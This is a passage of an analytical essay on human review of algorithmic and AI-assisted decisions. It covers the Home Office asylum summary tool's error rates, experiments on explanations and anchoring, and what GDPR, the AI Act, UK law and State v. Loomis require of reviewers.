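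Outsiders can't easily find out more. A member of the public asked for information about the pilot evaluation, but the Information Commissioner ruled in June 2026 that the Home Office could withhold it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

The department interviewed caseworkers, including 11 after the second phase, to look for over-reliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a summary can influence a decision by leading someone to skip a page, and people can't report the effect of a page they didn't read. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment also seemed unaware of how the score had changed their decisions.

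### What 203 checks found after the rollout

In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the department had given the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April that year. The rollout may have been gradual, since on 28 April the minister then responsible described the tool as "not yet fully operational" in a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

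The report draws on parliamentary answers, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives its main figures. Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed. They then checked 56 at a second stage, and 30 failed again. For the first check, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports 139 passes and 45 failures.

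That leaves 19 summaries, which the specialists presumably flagged for a second look without failing them. If so, 64 should have gone to the second stage, eight more than the specialists examined there. The final failure rate was therefore between 15% and 19%, depending on how many of those eight count as failures.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203 |
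| Reasons for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |
| Failure rate | 9% | 22% at first review, at least 15% after the second |

The new rates are higher than the pilot's, significantly so according to Open Rights Group, but the tests differ, so the increase doesn't show that the tool got worse. An accurate summary can fail the newer test for being unhelpful. A summary can also pass without the decisive fact because, as Illingworth points out, specialists score whether the most important facts were left out, but a bad score on that criterion cannot make a summary fail. In the police search example, a summary that omitted the warrant could pass.

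Open Rights Group also reports that specialists checked only an estimated 0.3% of summaries. The estimate is based on about 70,000 cases over the four months, because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If some caseworkers started late, there were fewer summaries and the true share is higher.

If the department picked the 203 at random, they are enough to estimate the error rate to within about five or six percentage points, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. But checking such a small share no longer protects individual claimants, because almost every faulty summary reaches a caseworker after the rollout. In the pilot, specialists removed faulty summaries before caseworkers could read them, so the pilot can't show how these summaries affect decisions.

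Caseworkers seldom report faults in the summaries. The inbox for complaints about the tool received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth, while the specialists rejected at least 30 of just 203 summaries. Either caseworkers rarely noticed the faults or they rarely reported them. A caseworker who spots a mistake and corrects it from the transcript has little reason to email about it.

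Ministers' main reassurance, given in a written parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's page *Asylum*, is that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes came from reading transcripts faster, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes too far, because caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and someone who has already read the transcript once may reasonably skip a second reading. But the evaluation reports only how long caseworkers took, not whether they read the whole transcript, so it can't show how often the summary replaced a first reading.

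Claimants are the most likely to notice a missing fact. They can correct the record of their interview but don't see the summary. Norris told Parliament that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, so they also don't learn that the tool exists.

The department responds to the criticism by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". It also says it monitors the tools' performance and will publish updated evaluations of the rollout. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) includes this response and adds that the borders inspector may investigate. The inspector had already found the effectiveness and reliability of one tool to be "varied".

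Open Rights Group also questions the promised efficiency. According to Electronic Immigration Network, the group's analysis found that the monthly number of asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims could all explain this. A saving of 23 minutes would also be too small to notice in a wait of weeks or months.

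### A tool that sends readers to the source

The department's other tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries by finding and summarising official policy notes. The caseworker then has to open the full note. In a separate pilot, the Home Office reported that 50 caseworkers with this tool spent an average of 37 minutes less per case than 30 caseworkers without it. Users said that the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their questions.

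A policy note is also easier to check than an interview. Many caseworkers use the same notes, so one of them may know that an answer has left something out, while only a few people will read a particular claimant's transcript. Even so, Electronic Immigration Network reports that the department had stopped testing the search tool by August 2026.

Judges who hear asylum appeals can use summaries too. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, which can summarise the evidence, build a timeline and list the points in dispute. Judges must do the analysis themselves, but they may pay less attention to a point that is missing from the list.

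The judges may also use the software to look for omissions in their decisions. This could catch an overlooked fact if the software compares the decision with the original evidence, but not if it compares the decision with a summary that also leaves the fact out.

### Canada's spreadsheet

Electronic Immigration Network reports that, according to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the British tools are objectionable because they create new text for the decision-maker rather than just indexing or organising the source. Canada's Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, is closer to organising. The immigration department uses it for visitor visas and for study and work permits. It copies data from the department's case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can look at many applications in rows instead of opening them one at a time. The department says Chinook contains no artificial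 intelligence and makes no decisions.

Copying avoids the danger that a language model's output will include something nobody said, but copying can still leave information out. If an applicant explains a gap in her bank records in a letter, and the spreadsheet has no column for the letter, the officer will find her explanation only by opening the file.

In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit argued that nobody could call the decision reasonable without knowing how reliable Chinook was. The Federal Court disagreed and considered the software irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's job was to judge whether that decision was fair and reasonable. The ruling doesn't address whether officers who work from spreadsheet rows overlook more than those who open each file. An applicant can still complain that an officer ignored a document, but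 he has to work this out from the reasons he receives and then go to court.

### Passages against AI-written text

Si and colleagues tested more directly whether AI-written text can replace its sources in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023). They asked 80 online workers to judge whether factual claims were true. Some workers read passages that a search system had retrieved, some read a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and some read both. These conditions resemble giving reviewers only the file, only a summary, or both, although a few retrieved passages contain much less information than a case file.

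Workers who read the explanations were about as accurate as those who read the passages, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Since overall accuracy was about equal, the explanations must have helped more than the passages in cases where the explanations were right. An office that looked only at average accuracy and speed would choose the explanations, and its mistakes would be concentrated among the people whose cases the model had got wrong.

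Workers who saw both the passages and the model's explanation were no more accurate than those who saw the passages alone. Offices that expect the original documents to correct a faulty summary may therefore find that they do not. In another version, workers saw the model's arguments for both sides. They relied less on wrong explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than workers who saw only the passages.

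These explanations gave reasons for a conclusion, while an asylum summary is only supposed to report what the claimant said. A neutral summary might therefore influence readers less, but it could also make them less suspicious because it offers no conclusion to dispute.

### Explanations of a score

An explanation of a risk score covers only the model's inputs, but it might still help a reviewer who has the file decide when to distrust the score. The fraud analysts became more confident with explanations but hardly more accurate.

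Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested explanations on 559 online participants. Each participant read 30 short profiles of real defendants and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each was to commit another crime before trial. The profiles gave the six facts the model used, plus race and gender. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the model's score, and four more saw the profiles, the score and an explanation. No group saw the score without the profile.

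One explanation listed every fact that had raised or lowered the score, and another listed only the most influential fact in each direction. The other two were counterfactual, showing how the defendant would have had to differ for the model to give the opposite rating. For example, a high-risk defendant might have counted as low-risk if he had been 20 years older and had one earlier conviction. Participants given counterfactual explanations saw three such altered profiles per defendant. Any of the six facts could change in the "diverse" version, but only age, earlier convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change in the "selective" version.

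The researchers scored each prediction as

1 − (f − o)²

where f is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if not. They then calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each group had covered:

gain = (group's score − score with profile alone) ÷ (model's score − score with profile alone)

A gain of 0 means participants did no better than people without the model's score, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the model.

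| What participants saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Model's score and all the factors | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Model's score and the top factors | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Model's score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Model's score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The model's prediction score was 0.80, and the published gains imply about 0.71 for people with the profile alone. Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but none of the explanations helped further, and every group would have done better by copying the model. None of these results is impressive, since answering 50% for every defendant would score 0.75, which is better than people with the profile alone and about as good as most of the groups that had help.

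One result favours explanations. When the model was wrong, participants who saw diverse counterfactuals did better than those who saw its score without an explanation. But they did no better overall, so they probably did worse when the model was right. That could happen if the counterfactuals only made them rely on the model less. The result could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested four kinds of explanation. If none had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test would be nearly 19%, assuming the tests were independent.

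On average, participants rated the explanations moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not make better predictions. One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed how the model's decision could have been different but not why the model had made the decision it did.

Explanations may also have made it easier for people to act on their existing beliefs about the model. In every group that saw the model's score, participants lowered it more for Black defendants than for white ones, and some wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the difference was 0.15 points on the ten-point scale with an unexplained score and 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. The adjustments did not make predictions more accurate overall, whether or not they were fair to individual defendants.

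Other experiments have had similar results. Schemmer and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) and found that people performed better with an explained prediction than without any AI, but no better than with the prediction alone.

None of these participants had to rely on an explanation instead of the evidence. In the pretrial experiment, they would have lost little information if they had, because a list of all six inputs and their values would have contained everything in the profile except race and gender. The same list would reproduce only a few lines of a 100-page case file.

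## What the law asks of human review

Laws on automated decisions rarely specify what a reviewer must see. Most restrict decisions made without a person and leave regulators and courts to decide how much the person must do. One way to compare these laws is to check whether an official's approval would satisfy each one if he saw the risk score but not the case file.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, people must at least be able to bring in a human,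 give their point of view and contest the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was fined €825 million over decisions of this kind.

Read literally, Article 22 requires only that a person be present. An office could pay someone to click "confirm" on every score and claim that none of its decisions was solely automated. To prevent this, European data protection authorities wrote in joint guidance, which Green quotes, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The early European and British guidance, as summarised in Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, requires reviewers to actively check a recommendation and consider all available input data.

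In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, wanted reviewers to have information the system had not considered, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) gives the example of a recruitment system that counts years of experience while a person assesses skills that no application form can capture. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch authority's July 2025 guidance also expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An official who sees only a score would not meet these expectations.

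Review can also come too late. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter to the Dutch junior finance minister, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax administration to plan how to check its automated selection tools against Article 22. If a model alone selects whom to investigate, an official who later reads every selected file has taken no part in the selection, even though being selected may already affect people significantly.

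### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

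The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not do so because banks generally don't have the information.

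A score still falls under Article 22 if the employee who makes the final decision nearly always follows it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding that lenders do this, so a court could reach a different conclusion about lenders who follow the score less often. The judges didn't specify how often a score must be followed for Article 22 to apply. It is unclear how they would treat a tool that people often override in one direction but seldom in the other, as the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues did.

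A fixed percentage for how often reviewers agree with the score would not reveal careless review. Suppose a score leads to 100 refusals, of which 95 are right. A careful employee with the full file catches the five mistakes and agrees with the score 95% of the time, the same rate as an employee who reverses five refusals at random.

### A right to an explanation

In 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can demand to know about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment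 of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. If it claims trade secrets, a court can examine them in private.

The right to be given reasons for a decision belongs to the applicant and does not entitle a reviewer to see anything. But reviewers can't pass on reasons they never received, as officials found in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

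Better human review can also weaken an applicant's right to an explanation of the score. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, organisations must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" at least when a decision falls under Article 22, which covers solely automated decisions. If a reviewer seriously considers the file, the decision is no longer solely automated, even if the score influenced the reviewer.

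### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, partly closes this gap. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including tools for credit scoring and public benefits. People who believe such a decision has harmed them can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final decision.

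Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, uses the article to clarify that human intervention is meant to protect people from the negative effects of algorithmic decisions.

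These requirements concern understanding the system, and Article 14 does not expressly entitle a reviewer to see the case file. An official given only a score, a manual and the power to reject the score could formally comply, but would have little basis for deciding when to reject it. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, is stricter. Two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, which would be hard to do without seeing the images.

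Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people will presumably have to wait for it as well.

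### Britain's new rules

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

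Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that people would lose their right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data are involved.

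Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to count very limited review as meaningful.

A much weaker test applies to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it, so a decision reviewed by an official who sees only a score would not count as entirely automated.

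For most other organisations, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, states that the reviewer must be able to change the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to do so, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision, because spot checks leave some people without any review.

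The condition about data rules out reviewing the score alone, but it may not require the whole file. A list of the model's inputs might satisfy it, although in 2019 the ICO also wanted reviewers to have contextual information, which such a list would leave out. The ICO describes its conditions as non-exhaustive, so it may still expect more.

The training condition is a problem for DWP because its officials don't know that a model was involved and so can hardly understand its logic. DWP could reply that its officials decide each request afresh, which seems a reasonable defence because they can't defer to a score they never see.

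Giving reviewers access to the evidence isn't enough if they don't read it. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, describes a hiring manager who could see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager had been trained to review every candidate but only glanced at those rated red before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated. Under the same process, a successful candidate may get a human decision while a rejected one does not. Most employers the ICO dealt with thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making them.

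The guidance may still change. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish the final version in summer 2026 and that a statutory code would probably not take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report from 13 November, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### A sentencing score with warnings

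In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence that a judge had imposed after seeing a COMPAS score. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not properly challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court allowed the use of the score, partly because Loomis could check the answers and criminal record behind it and partly because the judge had discretion.

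In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings with future risk scores. Judges must learn, for example, that the developer keeps the weights secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. There is little experimental support for such warnings, since a warning about racial bias made no detectable difference to accuracy in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment.

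The court also required judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence, which a judge with only a score could not do. Green objects that the court's reasoning contradicts itself. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any sentence, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

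Binding law in Europe mostly requires that a person be involved or that they understand the system. The expectation that reviewers examine the evidence in a case comes mainly from regulators' guidance.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do or have | Could an official with only a score comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, read literally | Take some part in the decision | Possibly |
| European regulators' guidance | Consider the input data and other relevant factors | No |
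| AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system and be able to reverse its output | Possibly |
| British general rule, as the ICO's draft interprets it | Consider the data and factors behind each decision | No |
| British rule for the intelligence services | Have an opportunity to influence the decision | Yes |
| *State v. Loomis* | Give other factors that support the sentence | No |

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

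Green's criticism applies to the strict rules as well as the lax ones. He examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 required human discretion, and 7 required meaningful human involvement. None of the 7 precisely defined "meaningful", but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to understand the algorithm, overrule it, and weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm.

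He argues that none of this works reliably. Judges can already overrule risk scores, but they have often done so to jail people whom a tool recommended releasing. Explanations have not helped people make better use of predictions, and in one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias persists even after people receive training and explicit instructions to verify a system. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

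Green also thinks that the task itself is unreasonable. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then expect the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. This is harder than making a prediction, as some arithmetic confirms. Suppose a score gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in a share p of cases, and a reviewer reverses a share a of the wrong answers and a share b of the right ones. His overrides improve accuracy only if

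p × a > (1 − p) × b

If the score is wrong in 20% of cases, he must reverse wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which he reverses right ones. If it is wrong in 10%, he must do so at more than nine times the rate. The better the model, the more discerning the reviewer has to be. (This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A reviewer who mainly prevents the worse kind could be useful with a lower ratio.)

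Green argues that requiring human review does harm even when the reviewer is useless, because it makes flawed tools look safe. It also lets agencies and vendors praise the algorithm when things go well and blame the operator when they don't. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If a tool is unjust even when accurate, Green thinks better review makes matters worse, because critics will find it harder to argue against using the tool at all.

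He would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, and he would ban some uses, such as face recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people alone would decide. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, it would mostly decide alone, since too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. In the mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless tests showed that it helped them.

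Agencies would run these tests first with lay people and then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring the results after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

### Were the reviewers set up to fail?

Defenders of human review can reply that many reviewers failed because they lacked evidence, time or authority. CAIDP, an advocacy group, told the Dutch regulator that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on Britain's public sector, describes good review as timely, meaningful and competent. If these defenders are right, experiments on volunteers who spend 20 seconds on a short profile are a poor guide to what a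 caseworker with a full file can do.

A lack of evidence probably explains some failures. The Allegheny County hotline workers and the Colorado teams did comparatively well, and they could all open the families' records and depart from the score. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result, and the Colorado trial appeared after his article.

But giving reviewers more evidence doesn't reliably fix the problem. Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether radiologists saw the clinical history, and found no sign that having it helped them make better use of the AI's predictions. The hiring manager in the ICO's example had the candidates' answers but barely looked at them.

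Lack of time is a plausible explanation, but researchers have hardly tested it. The bail judges held very short hearings, so more time might have helped. To find out, researchers would have to give some reviewers more time than others for the same cases and scores.

Lack of authority is the least convincing explanation, because authority lets reviewers introduce mistakes as well as correct them. Few reviewers have more authority than judges, yet Angelova and colleagues estimate that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm.

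The reply could also become impossible to refute, because after any failure someone can say that the reviewers needed more time or training. An agency can avoid this by specifying in advance the time and training its reviewers will have and testing them under those conditions, much as Green proposes.

But his standard would be hard to meet. The Dane County trial, with 1,891 cases, could not distinguish a useful tool from a harmful one. A trial would need about 7,000 cases in each group to reliably detect a fall in the error rate from 25% to 23%, even if researchers could observe every outcome. Many local agencies will never have that many cases. Starting with lay volunteers might also lead an agency to drop a tool that would help experienced staff, because volunteers can't use contextual information as well as staff can.

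A test with planted errors would need far fewer cases. With 200 wrong scores and 200 right ones, an agency could estimate a and b in the formula above to within about seven percentage points each. It could then reject an arrangement if reviewers clearly reverse right and wrong scores at about the same rate.

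## Ways to arrange evidence and score

A third group of researchers would give reviewers both the case file and the risk score. They think the order and form in which reviewers see them matter more than the choice between them. One official might read a claimant's file, record a decision and then see a score of 0.83. Another might open the same file and find a red "high risk" label at the top. Both officials end up with the same information, and Blackwell's perfect reasoner would make the same decision either way. Their view is therefore a claim about how real people behave, and only experiments can support it.

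### Evidence first, score second

In one arrangement, reviewers record a provisional decision from the file before they see the score, and can revise it afterwards. This should reduce anchoring, and it shows the office what each reviewer thought without the score.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI tool's results. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering such a tool. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and marked it with a red triangle if the estimate was at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the tool's results together, while eight made their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's results. The correct answer was the majority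 view of at least ten other radiologists. Nobody worked from the tool's results alone.

| | X-ray and AI together | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Marked findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

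("Clear" findings are those on which the lead radiologist's criteria predicted the least disagreement.)

Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start agreed with them more than those who saw them later, whether the results were right or wrong. On clear findings, they were two points more accurate when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences are real, delaying the AI's results improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. This tool was wrong on about 6% of all findings. But the four-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the calculation counts every mistake as equally bad.

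Overall accuracy says little here, since only 7% of the findings were present.

The radiologists who diagnosed first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the number that conflicted with the AI's. Their results are therefore nearly the same as those of people working from the file alone. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A provisional decision may protect reviewers from anchoring on the score by making them anchor on their own first answer. The committees at BancaMia, which almost never changed a provisional decision, may also have anchored on their first answers.

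Studies of online participants have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite two in which it helped to have people answer before seeing the algorithm's advice. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. In the other, by Green and Chen, answering first made predictions slightly more accurate. But in the 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people who answered first ended up closer to the score.

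The extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate delay.

### A triangle at 60%

The same experiment gives some evidence that the form of a score matters. Estimates of 59% and 60% mean practically the same thing, but only the second came with a red triangle. Among radiologists who saw everything together, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points at the 60% threshold.

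The triangle probably didn't cause the whole jump. Radiologists who diagnosed first showed a jump of 11 points at the same line, although they had given nearly all their answers before any triangle appeared. The difference between the two groups' jumps, about 13 points, is a better estimate of the triangle's effect. This difference came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care. For life-threatening findings, the two groups reported marked findings about equally often (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists examined the X-ray more carefully for these.

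Labels had less effect in Allegheny County. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) describes what screeners at the child protection hotline saw: a label calling for an investigation for the highest-risk referrals, and a score for the others. The county also made investigation the default for the highest-risk referrals, but later reported that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model".

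### When Allegheny's screeners see the score

The county's procedure is close to evidence first for the screener, who takes the call, but not for the supervisor, who makes the final decision. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) lists the screener's tasks as collecting information, rating risk and safety, and then generating the score. The procedure in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) likewise has screeners generate the score once they have complete data on the people involved, the risk and safety ratings, and the allegations. According to an ethical review package from Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2018), this step was expected to come a few hours after the call.

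Screeners therefore rate the family before they see its score, but none of these accounts describes a provisional decision on whether to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) requires only that staff generate the score before the decision is final. The supervisor, who has the most authority, considers the details of the call, the score and the screener's recommendation together, and so has no protection from anchoring.

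Delaying the score also has risks. In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led screeners to sort referrals into piles by apparent seriousness before completing the usual checks. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile were later found to have high scores, sometimes after a week or two. An office that shows the evidence first needs to limit how long it delays the score.

### Using the score only to select cases

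An agency can also use the score to choose cases and then hide it from the person who decides them, so that person can't anchor on it.

In Allegheny County, screeners and their supervisors see the risk score, but the investigator who visits the family and the courts do not. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county withheld it "so as not to bias them". In 2019 the county considered sharing the score with managers of investigations, because too many high-risk families were still not getting services. As of April 2024 it was still withholding the score from investigators and all other caseworkers.

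Investigators don't know the scores, so evaluators can use their findings to test the model. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county accepted families for services in 45% of investigated referrals with a mandatory flag, 41% of those with a high score, 37% of those with a medium score and 35% of those with a low score. The differences are small, but screeners had sent only 31% of low-scoring referrals for investigation, presumably those with the most worrying allegations. The differences would probably be larger if the county investigated a random sample of referrals.

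The county's FAQ doesn't mention any random sample. Investigating families at random would be hard to justify, since a home visit is much more intrusive than a delayed payment. But investigators still can't infer much from receiving a case, because screeners send them families from every part of the scale.

DWP hides the score and the model's role from its officials, and mixes in a control group. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports similar safeguards for an algorithm that the campaign group had investigated since 2021. Foxglove concludes that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. That seems right about the caseworker's judgement, but the algorithm still influences whose claims get reviewed.

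A larger control group hides the model's choices better but leaves less fraud to find. In an invented example, 6% of high-risk requests and 2% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, and officials can review 1,000. If all 1,000 are high-risk, they contain 60 frauds. Replacing 100 of them with random requests reduces this to 56, but an official who knows the proportions can still assume that nearly every case is high-risk. Replacing 500 hides the selection far better but leaves only 40 frauds, and 500 randomly chosen people have to wait for a review.

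### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes what he calls evaluative AI, in which the reviewer chooses which possibilities to consider and the system displays evidence for and against each. This would replace the usual arrangement, in which the system recommends an answer and the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

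Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses weights of evidence. The standard definition is

weight = log(P(fact | hypothesis true) ÷ P(fact | hypothesis false))

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 30% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones come with a new bank account. A new account is three times as common among fraudulent requests, so its weight is about 0.48, the base-10 logarithm of 3. If a long work record appears in 20% of fraudulent requests and 60% of honest ones, its weight is about −0.48. The two weights cancel out, so a single score would look unremarkable. Showing them separately lets the reviewer see that the evidence conflicts.

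In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this display than with an AI recommendation or with an AI explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, but were slightly more likely than people who received recommendations to reject its output when it was right. The experiments compared ways of displaying a model's output, so they can't show whether any is better than a full case file.

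These results are more encouraging than those of Si and colleagues, whose participants saw arguments for both sides but were no more accurate than people who read the source passages. Numerical weights may be harder to fake than fluent arguments, but the tasks also differed.

Weights can mislead a reviewer who forgets the base rate. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, a new account that triples the odds of fraud raises the probability only to about 3%. Reviewers also can't simply add the weights of facts that overlap, as a new account and a recent move might. The display can only include facts the model uses, so the unsigned tenancy agreement could still be missing.

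Reviewers presumably also need time to consider several possibilities. Miller concedes that recommendations may work best for "making decisions at scale", which describes much of what a benefits office does.

### Separate ratings before an overall judgement

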